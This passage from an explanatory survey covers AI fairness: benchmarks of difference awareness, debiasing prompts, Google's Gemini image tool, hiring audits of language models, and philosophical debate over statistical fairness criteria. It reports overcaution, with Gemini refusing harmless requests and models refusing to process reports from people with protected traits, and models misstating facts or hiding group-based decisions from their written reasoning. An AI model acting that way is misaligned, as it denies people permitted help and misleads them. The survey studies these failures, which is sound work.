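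Each test has 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the right answer is one of two groups. In the other half, the right answer is that the groups are equal or that neither qualifies. The difference-awareness score is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. The contextual-awareness score is the number of those correct answers divided by the same number plus the number of times the model picked a group in the second half. If a model picks the right group in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the other 1,000, it scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 for contextual awareness. Guessing gives a third on both.

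Wang and colleagues ran the tests in late 2024 on ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, which had nearly perfect results on older fairness tests, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts from earlier papers, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Models sometimes changed correct answers to false ones, such as from saying that women were overrepresented in an occupation to saying that neither sex was. The asylum test was an exception, perhaps because the prompts made the models more willing to grant one group's claim than to reject both.

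Scores fell most on the normative tests, where a lower score means less agreement with the values behind the test. Someone who opposes affirmative action would not call a lower score an error. The smaller falls on the descriptive tests are better evidence that debiasing prompts can make a model misstate facts. However, one of the four prompts is an unfair test of this because it tells the model to answer as if all protected characteristics had been removed from the question, which makes no sense when the question is about which religion is more common.

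Prompts that encouraged the models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the normative tests, but the models also picked a group more often when they should have treated both alike. Ordinary instruction tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved both scores in the five models that Wang and colleagues could compare. The damage they found therefore came from the added debiasing prompts, not from instruction tuning as a whole.

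### Repeating the test on newer models

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the normative half of the tests on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model answered a question, received a debiasing instruction and answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-5.6 Luna before and after it was told to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's overall accuracy figures.

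| Test | One group is right: before | After | Equal treatment is right: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 17% | 0% | 97% | 98% |
| Phrases | 27% | 9% | 92% | 96% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 5% | 44% | 100% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 2% | 96% | 100% |

On affirmative action, before the instruction, the model favoured a group in more than half of the cases where the test called for equal treatment. Afterwards, it chose equal treatment almost every time, even where the test called for treating groups differently.

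The results differed for other models. Kimi-K2.6 distinguished between groups less often on all four tests, but GLM-5.1's score on harmful phrases rose from 13% to 51%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They propose asking the model whether group membership matters before asking for an answer. On affirmative action questions, this method made GPT-5.6 Luna distinguish between groups more often, but not more accurately. Its score rose from 77% to 90% when the right answer was one group, but fell from 44% to about 14% when the right answer was equal treatment.

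These results leave out the descriptive tests, so they don't show whether debiasing prompts still make new models get facts wrong. Scores on those tests can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness on the occupation test ranged from 0.14 to 0.71 across 22 prompt combinations. The range for Ministral 3 14B was much narrower, from 0.59 to 0.73.

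Retraining can help more than a prompt. *DART* (2026) describes a training method that raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, from 39.0% to 68.8%. The first round of training also produced more harmful explanations, so the method includes a second round to repair them.

### Exaggerated differences

Models also exaggerate group differences. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares people's survey answers with those of language models answering as members of different groups. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the US General Social Survey, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation in the survey and up to 67% in the models' answers.

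Something similar happens when models invent workers. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares these workers with US labour statistics across 41 occupations. It reports that the models generate too few women in mostly male jobs and too many in mostly female ones. In the median occupation, where about 36% of real workers were women, the models' share of women was 6.1 percentage points too low.

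A model can get the overall average right and still be wrong about individual groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' predictions of survey answers with a rule that gave every demographic group the same average answer. The rule was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 comparisons. The title of another 2026 paper, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating Media in Local Languages*, describes a gap between models' answers and the media they generate.

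These studies didn't compare the same models with and without a bias correction, so they can't show whether correction reduced or increased the errors. They do show that a model can understate group differences in one task and exaggerate them in another. An instruction that pushes every answer towards equality could correct the exaggeration but make the understatement worse.

### Google's pictures of people

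In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could create images of people, then suspended it about three weeks later. Users had received historically false pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024). Gemini had also apparently refused to make images of white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

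Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those for a particular kind of person or a historical setting. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

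Raghavan did not report how often either fault occurred. Wan, Wu and colleagues measured the first fault in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, using 756 fact-checked test cases (*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024). Instructions to make images more diverse increased the number of racial and gender groups shown but made historical scenes less accurate. Giving the model historical facts made the images significantly more accurate while keeping them diverse.

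Some later methods have the same weakness. *FairImagen* (2025) presents a way to correct image models without retraining them, and reports that the method added women to scenes in which the historical figures were men.

A request for "a doctor" is different, because only a set of pictures, not a single one, can match or depart from the real demographic proportions, and the user may not want it to match them. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose a target, such as equal numbers of each skin tone or the proportions in the United States. It then writes a separate prompt for each group.

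Excessive caution can also make models discard information in text. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found that models often refuse to process reports from people described by a protected trait. These refusals disproportionately affect the groups the caution is meant to protect. Telling a model to be careful increased refusals, while scoring its trust in reports against verified outcomes reduced them.

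### Language models as recruiters

Researchers test whether a language model treats job applicants equally by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, as Agan and Starr did with human employers. Any consistent difference in its decisions then comes from the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs each and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

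GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively black names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with 108 large US companies. None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

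Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but their study included only one model from 2023, and the models differ in many other ways.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that anti-bias instructions worked well in simple hiring tests but often failed once the prompt included a company's name, location and description of its culture. In one model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap in favour of black applicants grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured black and female applicants, even after the researchers removed all language about diversity from the company description. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

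The bias does not always run in the same direction, however. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favoured non-white candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language, while some penalised them when the advertisement emphasised cultural fit. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models chose women more often than equally qualified men. They also favoured white software engineers over black ones when they could decline to choose, but not when they had to pick someone.

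The newest of these audits, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much smaller differences between demographic groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names on a five-point scale, a difference that was not significant after that correction. Being listed first in a ranking helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did.

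Their prompts were short, and most runs did not let the models reason before answering. The results are therefore good evidence against large gaps in simple screening tasks, but they don't rule out the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic company descriptions. The models also identified the more obvious tests as tests, and ranked otherwise identical applications equally, whether they differed in the race suggested by the name or only in hobbies.

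### Correcting a decision without erasing knowledge

When instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. Their method, which is closely related to LEACE, moves the activations to the midpoint between the averages for white and black applicants while the model reads an application, and does the same for men and women.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to measure general ability, fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, about 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B, and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3 12B (from 73.2% to 69.5%).

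MMLU covers many subjects, so it can't show specifically whether an edited model still describes group differences correctly. Karvonen and Marks wanted to neutralise the model's decisions, not remove all its knowledge of race and gender. The edit is applied while the model runs, so an employer could use it for screening and switch it off when the same model answers questions about the workforce.

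A developer who builds the correction into training has to separate these cases in advance. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, did this at Meta with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the two answers should be the same, should differ, or could do either.

They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that a second "reward" model scores highly, made answers more helpful but also more dependent on race and gender. Part of the cause was the reward model, which scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

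Their most successful method took the answers to both prompts in a pair, swapped the demographic words where necessary, and scored them all under the same prompt. Training then penalised any difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers, but only for pairs whose answers should be the same. This made those answers more consistent without reducing the quality of answers that should differ. The model was still less consistent than before reinforcement learning, and the experiments used a small model and covered only two racial groups and two genders.

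The method also depends on the labels. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about when race or gender should change an answer, and chose not to release their scoring rules as a standard for others.

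## Is it wrong to judge a person by a true group statistic?

When a default costs three times what a good loan earns, a lender that knows each applicant's group refuses everyone in group B, including 320 people who passed its test and would have repaid. The lender has made no statistical mistake, because people in B who pass repay less often than people in A who pass. Philosophers disagree about whether it has wronged anyone. Most of their arguments concern what one person may believe about another, and only some apply to a bank or a model.

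### Gendler's dilemma

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman gave him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first black member, and nearly all of its many attendants were black. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, points out that the woman's assumption was consistent with the base rates, since a black man in the lobby was very likely to be staff.

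Gendler argues that people in a racially unequal society face a dilemma. The argument has four premises:

- Injustice has made some traits more common in one racial group than in another.
- A rational person takes known base rates into account when judging individuals.
- Anyone who does so will treat members of the groups differently, both deliberately and automatically.
- Equity forbids treating people differently in this way.

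So it seems "impossible to be both rational and equitable". People can avoid learning the statistics or ignore them, but then they know less and make worse predictions. They can also learn the statistics and suppress their reactions, which takes effort. In experiments that Gendler cites, white students did worse on a test of mental control after a polite conversation with a black student than after one with a white student.

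Gendler's example of ignoring base rates comes from a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, which Madva describes in more detail in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*. Participants read about an executive setting home insurance premiums. In three towns, 10% of houses suffered fire or break-in damage each year, and in three others less than 1% did. Participants tended to accept higher premiums for the riskier towns, unless they also learned that those towns were 85% black and the others 85% white. Gendler allows that equal premiums might be fair, and that people could take the statistic into account and then discount it. This suggests that an insurer could know the risk without charging for it.

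Critics mostly accept the premise about injustice and attack the others.

### Stereotypes bring errors of their own

Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, argues that relying on a stereotype often makes people's beliefs less accurate, even if the stereotype reflects a real difference. In one experiment, people who watched a film of a woman were more likely to remember that she drank beer if they believed she was a waitress, and that she wore glasses if they believed she was a librarian, although she did both. In another, 75% of participants called a shove violent when a black person shoved a white person, but only 17% did when the roles were reversed.

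Puddifoot accepts that a true statistic can improve a guess about someone when we know nothing else about them. But a hiring panel usually has a whole application to read, and a stereotype can distort how the panel remembers and interprets it. Hiding the applicants' sex could therefore make the panel's judgments more accurate as well as fairer.

The woman in the Cosmos Club case also made an ordinary mistake by relying on one statistic and overlooking better evidence. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, notes that Franklin was eighty, was hosting guests and wasn't wearing the attendants' uniform. Gardiner adds that people often exaggerate what group differences imply about individuals. Very few people of any race commit robbery, so even a real difference in robbery rates is almost no evidence that a particular man is a robber.

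These points weaken the dilemma in everyday life, but not for the 320 applicants. The bank's estimate of 72.7% for people in B who pass already combines the test result with the group's base rate, giving each the correct weight. A loan officer may also misremember an application, but a statistical model uses the data as recorded. Puddifoot's argument is therefore a good reason to hide group membership from a loan officer who reads files, but a much weaker reason to remove it from a well-fitted model.

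Puddifoot, by contrast, argues in *Stereotyping Patients* that treating patients fairly can require using group information, because doctors have a duty to identify their patients' needs. In one example, a patient comes from a poor area where bad housing has caused many cases of lead poisoning. The symptoms resemble those of other conditions, so a doctor who ignores the patient's background could miss the cause. However, using group information also exposes doctors to the errors of stereotyping.

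### Knowing a statistic without using it

Madva questions the step from knowing a statistic to acting on it, arguing that what matters is how readily the knowledge comes to mind. Someone who wants to recognise discrimination needs to know the common stereotypes, but doesn't need to think of them when meeting a job applicant.

People can train themselves to do this to some extent. In a simulated shooting task, many participants are quicker to shoot unarmed black people than unarmed white people. Participants who rehearsed the plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot" showed less of this bias. The plan directs their attention to the gun, which is what the task is about, without requiring them to forget anything.

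Madva also denies that the people in the insurance study were irrational. Nobody had told them to maximise the company's profit. Liberal participants objected to a policy that harmed people who were already disadvantaged. They didn't dispute the damage figures or claim that equal premiums would make more money. If their aim was to avoid adding to an injustice, they had used the information about race correctly.

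This convincingly answers the insurance case, but not the main question. Madva says that people should use a stereotype when it is relevant to their task, and group membership is relevant to a bank that wants to maximise profit. Controlling one's attention can't settle the moral question of whether the bank may pursue that aim when doing so harms 320 creditworthy people.

Applied to models, Madva's view suggests keeping the information and restricting its use. A bank could use repayment rates by group to forecast its total losses or check its records for errors, but not to make decisions about applicants. The edit that Karvonen and Marks applied to language models is similar, because an employer can turn it on for screening and leave it off for other tasks.

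### Do moral stakes change what it is rational to believe?

Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. Its supporters deny that the woman at the Cosmos Club was rationally required to believe Franklin was staff. Gardiner describes several of their reasons. Mark Schroeder argues that this kind of belief needs stronger evidence because, if false, it diminishes a person and adds to past injustice. Rima Basu says people should look for more evidence when the best available indicator results from a racist policy. Renée Bolinger stresses the total harm when many people make the same mistake, and distinguishes acceptable signals, such as a uniform, from unacceptable ones, such as race.

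Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, develop a related view for degrees of belief. In their example, a study finds that of 500 women working at universities, 150 are faculty and 350 are administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start work at a university, and have to judge how likely she is to be faculty.

The answer depends partly on what you believed before reading the study. Babic and Johnson King represent this earlier belief as imaginary observations. Someone who starts with one faculty member and one assistant arrives at (1 + 150)/(2 + 500), or about 30%. Someone who thinks it worse to underestimate Mary than to overestimate her might start with 300 faculty members and 100 assistants, and arrive at (300 + 150)/(400 + 500), or 50%. (The paper gives the average of this starting belief as 70%, but 300 out of 400 is 75%.) Both people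 follow the rules of probability, so Babic and Johnson King conclude that rationality permits the more generous estimate.

They accept that enough evidence will outweigh any reasonable prior. If the study had covered 5,000 women with the same proportions, the generous estimate would fall to 33%. A bank with tens of thousands of repayment records would therefore reach almost the same estimates whatever its moral views. The generous prior also amounts to a fairly confident belief that three-quarters of women at universities are faculty. The unfairness of a mistake about Mary seems an odd reason to hold that belief.

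Gardiner argues that moral encroachment makes related beliefs fit together badly. Suppose a waiter has good evidence that black diners tip less than average. If he predicts that all the other diners will tip more than average but refuses to predict that any diner will tip less, his beliefs may be kind, but they aren't rational. Gardiner adds that people sometimes need to apply statistics to individuals to recognise injustice. For example, a black man's higher chance of going to prison is an important fact about his own prospects.

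Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) offer a more general argument in *Morality Does Not Encroach*. Suppose Victor knows that 10 of the 1,000 women at a company are managers. He hears one of the women, Joan, in the corridor and knows nothing else relevant about her. The probabilities he assigns to each woman being a manager must add up to 10, so they average 1%. If he generously raises Joan's to 30%, the average for the other 999 must fall to 0.97%. He can therefore be generous to some of the women only at the expense of others.

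Victor might know only about a sample. If he checks 300 of the women at random and none is a manager, he could suspect that the sample was unrepresentative and still expect many managers among the rest. But if 100 of the 1,000 women were managers, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about one in 10¹⁷. Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that someone who keeps a high estimate for moral reasons must take far-fetched theories about the sampling seriously.

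The same arithmetic applies to the bank. Of the 440 people in B who pass, 320 would repay. A bank that knows this can't consistently give each of them an 80% chance, because it would then expect 352 to repay. But 80% is the correct score for a group-blind bank, given the information it has. Goodsell and Hawthorne's argument therefore counts against altering a model's estimates to make them kinder, but doesn't rule out withholding the group label from the model.

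### From belief to action

Goodsell and Hawthorne also doubt that the woman wronged Franklin mainly through her belief. They imagine a similar club where Sally, a union organiser from the same ethnic group as most of the staff, wrongly assumes that a member named Jim works there and introduces herself, hoping to talk about the union. She has evidence as good as the woman's at the Cosmos Club and makes the same mistake, but it is far from clear that she has wronged Jim. This suggests that the rude demand was the more serious wrong. They add that the risk of a racist insult can be a reason not to act on even a justified belief.

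A bank can take this approach without changing any probabilities. Refusing the 440 people in B who pass raises its profit by as much as 40 good loans earn, but turns away 320 people who would repay. The bank should therefore lend to all 440 if it values avoiding one wrongful refusal at more than an eighth of the profit on a good loan (40/320). Valuing it at exactly an eighth lowers the break-even chance of repayment from 75% to 72.7%. If a default costs five times what a good loan earns, avoiding a wrongful refusal has to be worth seven-eighths of that profit.

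In the most defensible version of the idea that higher moral stakes call for more justification, the model's best estimate stays the same, but the bank needs a stronger reason to refuse someone. The bank can still use a single approval threshold if it considers wrongful refusals equally bad in both groups, but it will need a lower one for B if it considers them worse there because of past injustice.

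Raising the bar can harm the group it is meant to protect. Lending to everyone in B who passes also means lending to 120 people who will default, and a default can damage a borrower's finances for years. Gendler quotes an estimate that removing racial inequality in wrongful convictions would lead to about 1,900 more murders a year, mostly of people from the minority group.

### Treating people as individuals

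The 320 applicants might complain that the bank judged them as members of a group instead of as individuals. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals requires giving reasonable weight to available, relevant evidence of how they have chosen to shape their own lives. It also requires not treating them as incapable of making their own future choices.

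The standard answer, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), is that every prediction generalises. Making airline pilots retire at a fixed age means judging them by what is typical at that age. Giving them a medical test instead would mean judging them by what is typical of people with the same results, which may be more accurate but is still a generalisation.

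Schauer's point applies to the bank's test. In group B, 80 people fail the test but would have repaid, and even a group-blind bank refuses them because most people who fail don't repay. If it is always wrong to judge people by what is typical of others, the bank wrongs these 80 people too, and it could never use a credit score. Basu comes close to accepting this conclusion. According to Gardiner, Basu argues that treating people as objects of prediction, as Sherlock Holmes does, is a moral mistake, even when the prediction is only about what they ate for breakfast.

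Eidelson's account is narrower and applies better to the 320. Suppose the test records how well applicants have paid their bills. When the bank refuses everyone in B, people with good records get the same answer as people with bad ones. The bank could reply that it did give weight to their records, since passing raised their estimated chance of repayment from 40% to 72.7%, which was still too low. That defence is reasonable if the bank had no better evidence, but poor if it could have cheaply checked applicants' recent accounts or offered them a small first loan.

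This view gives model builders a reason to collect more evidence about what people have done, so that the model relies less on group membership. It doesn't necessarily give them a reason to remove group membership from the model, because the same evidence of a person's choices can mean different things in different groups. Schauer also accepts that a society can have good reasons to forbid some accurate generalisations, including the danger that people will rely on race more than the evidence justifies.

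### Compounding injustice

A different objection depends on why group B repays less often. Hellman (2021) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that we have a reason not to do something if it would compound an earlier injustice. For example, if employers underpay women and a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her low income, the bank uses the result of one injustice to justify disadvantaging her further. Hellman (2023) adds that more accurate data can't solve this problem, because the difference in income is real.

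Hellman's principle fits the 320 less well than it first seems to. Suppose unjustly low wages explain the lower repayment rate in B. The people most harmed by low wages are probably more common among the 120 who pass and would default than among the 320 who would repay. Some of the 320 may never have been underpaid, and the bank refuses them because of what employers did to others. With a perfectly accurate model, the bank would lend to all 320 but still refuse the 120, who may have the stronger complaint under Hellman's principle.

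Following the principle also takes more than deleting the group label, because a model without the label can still compound the same injustice if it uses income. Avoiding this would mean restricting the use of accurate information about whether someone can afford a loan, which could lead people into debts they can't repay. Hellman describes the principle as one reason against an action, so a bank could weigh it against this risk.

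Lippert-Rasmussen's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* identifies several problems with Hellman's formulation of the duty. Lippert-Rasmussen also suggests, in the *Abstracts* of the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), that the intuitions behind it may reflect a different duty, which is not to make people who are already unjustly badly off even worse off. The two duties usually have the same implications, but not always. Suppose a bank has too little money to lend to everyone and chooses borrowers by lottery. If an underpaid woman loses, the bank doesn't offer her a loan, but her low income isn't its reason. The lottery therefore doesn't violate Hellman's duty, while a duty to protect the unjustly badly off might require giving her a better chance.

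A model designer who follows Hellman's principle checks whether past injustice explains what the inputs measure, while one who follows Lippert-Rasmussen's alternative looks at who ends up worse off, whichever inputs the model uses. Lippert-Rasmussen's is easier to apply, because a bank can see that an applicant is poor more easily than it can find out how much of the poverty an earlier injustice caused.

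Eidelson, in another of the workshop's abstracts, also doubts that the main problem is a wrong to the individual applicant, and is more concerned that accurate decisions can preserve unequal patterns, more closely as their accuracy increases. If the bank refuses all 320, they can't use its loans to buy homes, start businesses or build up a record of repayment, and the difference between the groups may persist. This gives the bank a reason to lend even to people in B who have never suffered an injustice themselves. The argument depends on consequences, so it could be wrong if the extra loans mostly led to damaging defaults. To find out, the bank would have to keep group labels and track how its borrowers fared, even if it never used the labels to decide who got a loan.

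## Does any statistical criterion measure fairness?

When base rates differ, no imperfect test can satisfy both separation and sufficiency. The bank faces a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both. Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that a large literature has simply assumed this.

### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) looks for a predictor that is clearly fair and checks which criteria it violates. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require satisfying it.

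In Hedden's example, everyone randomly receives a weighted coin and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. A label on each coin gives its exact chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It doesn't use the room assignments, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose also that the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates.

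| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature, and the predictor violates ten of them. Half the coins in each room land heads, so unequal base rates can't explain the violations. The predictor satisfies only calibration within groups, since a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. Hedden adds that if the predictor is perfectly fair, violating the other ten criteria doesn't make it even slightly unfair.

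If Hedden is right, the impossibility theorems don't describe a moral dilemma, because calibration is the only criterion in them that fairness might require. But calibration can still conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, and all we know is that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. A predictor can be calibrated in both rooms only if it uses the room. Hedden leans towards using it. By the same reasoning, a bank that deletes the group label could make its model less fair, because the scores may no longer be calibrated within each group.

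### Are the rooms too artificial?

Hedden acknowledges that race is very different from room membership. Race affects people's circumstances, and societies have oppressed people because of it. Chance would also almost never produce rooms as different as these. If we divided the 40 people at random into two rooms of 20, room A would get exactly these coins with a probability of about one in 138 billion. One possible case is enough for the argument, so this doesn't refute it. But anyone who found such a large difference between two real groups should suspect a cause other than luck.

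Viganò and colleagues object that the coin predictor reads each person's own chances from a label, whereas real models make inferences about one person from data on others. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, replies that we can easily change the example. Suppose a factory makes the coins in batches, and the labels come from earlier flips of other coins in the same batch. The predictor now uses data on other coins, but it is still fair.

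Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's objection is harder to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Nobody could improve the predictions for room B, because the labels already contain everything there is to know. A bank often could improve its predictions, for example by collecting records of rental payments from people with short credit histories. The coin case therefore shows that unequal errors need not be unfair when they are unavoidable, but a developer who could have reduced them can't use it as a defense.

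### Calibration and base rate tracking

Calibration is also a very weak guarantee of fairness. Stewart and colleagues give an example in which everyone in one racial group gets a score of 2/3 and everyone in another gets 1/3, matching the groups' base rates. These scores are perfectly calibrated, even though they depend only on race. In another example, which Fleisher takes from Benjamin Eva, a bank deliberately scores applicants by postcode alone to avoid lending to black people. If black and white residents of each postcode default at similar rates, the scores mean the same for both groups. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

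In a 2025 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hu questions whether calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. Unless a score is perfectly accurate, it can't be calibrated for every possible group. For example, among people given a score of 80%, the predicted outcome could occur 80% of the time in both groups A and B, but 95% of the time for people with steady jobs and 65% for people without them. Eva proposes checking only socially important groups, but statistics can't determine which groups are important, because that is a moral judgement.

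Fleisher denies that calibration is necessary for fairness. Suppose a city wants to remove lead paint, which is more common in the homes of black owners. Treatment is cheap and a missed case could poison a child, so the city gives every house the maximum risk score of 10. The scores are miscalibrated, since a 10 means a higher chance of lead for black owners than for white owners, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. The city's decision is fair, but the example is a weak argument against calibrated predictions, because the city could estimate each house's risk correctly and still treat them all.

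In 2022, Eva argued that fairness requires base rate tracking, meaning that gaps between groups' average scores match gaps in their base rates. On this view, a model should treat groups differently only as much as they really differ.

Sufficiency doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that in both groups, defendants who score 30% have a 40% chance of reoffending, and those who score 90% have a 60% chance. If a fifth of one group and four-fifths of the other get the higher score, their base rates are 44% and 56%, but their average scores are 42% and 78%. The scores exaggerate a 12-point difference in base rates to 36 points. Base rate tracking rules out this exaggeration, but so does full calibration, because a group's average calibrated score equals its base rate. Eva's criterion therefore matters mainly to people who accept sufficiency but not full calibration.

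The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a counterexample to the idea behind base rate tracking. People generally consider it fair that airports screen everyone's bags, even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Again, the example concerns what airports do with a risk estimate rather than the estimate itself.

Stewart and colleagues' impossibility theorem showed that base rate tracking doesn't resolve the conflict with separation either. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a weaker criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, and it is compatible with equalized odds even in realistic cases. Spanning is therefore easier to satisfy, but satisfying it doesn't show that a score is fair.

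### The case for comparing error rates

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is ill-suited to measuring fairness because it concerns what to believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns how we treat them. A jury that believes a man probably punched someone could find against him in a civil trial but acquit him in a criminal one, because a wrongful conviction is a worse mistake.

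One of Hellman's examples shows why unequal errors can seem unfair. Among well-prepared students, 60 of 66 women but only 16 of 38 men get an A. An A is about equally reliable for both sexes, since 75% of the women and 76% of the men who get one are well prepared. A well-prepared man might still reasonably complain that his chance of an A was less than half that of a well-prepared woman.

Hellman suggests comparing the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false-positive rate for black defendants was 44.9% and the false-negative rate was 28.0%, a ratio of 1.6. For white defendants, the rates were 23.5% and 47.7%, a ratio of 0.5. These ratios make it look as if the court worried more about releasing dangerous people when the defendants were black, and more about detaining harmless people when they were white.

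But the ratio can differ even if the court applies the same standard to everyone. In the coin example, a cut-off of 0.5 in both rooms produces a ratio of 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason for a court to check whether its records are accurate and whether its scores carry past injustice forward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King (2025) similarly treat a difference in the ratios as preliminary evidence that a decision-maker doesn't care equally about the groups.

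### The case against equal false-positive rates

Long goes further and argues that false-positive rates have no direct bearing on fairness. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip have to exclude people over six feet tall but know only each person's stride length. Men and women with the same stride length are equally likely to be too tall, so the organisers exclude everyone whose stride is above a certain length. They wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who would fit and 40 of the 80 men who would fit. To equalise those rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting some men who were just as likely to be too tall.

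Long argues that a fair procedure sets its threshold to give proper weight to what each person could lose from a mistake. The threshold can differ between groups if mistakes harm one group more, but a gap in false-positive rates alone is no reason to change it. For example, if a court gave cash benefits to high-risk defendants instead of detaining them, equal false-positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

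This is convincing as an argument about thresholds, but it doesn't fully answer the well-prepared man who got a C. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an idea of Grant's that helps explain complaints like his. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan find it harder to show that they would. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. Better evidence would help these people directly, whereas a lower threshold would also approve more people who would default.

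### Inframarginality

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) discuss the statistical problem behind these examples, called inframarginality. A decision-maker treats two groups alike if they apply the same standard to people at the margin, those closest to the threshold. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, so the two groups' error rates can differ even when the standard is the same.

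Suppose police search every car with at least a 20% chance of containing drugs. In group C, 100 cars have an 80% chance and 100 have a 10% chance. In group D, 100 cars have a 30% chance and 100 have a 10% chance.

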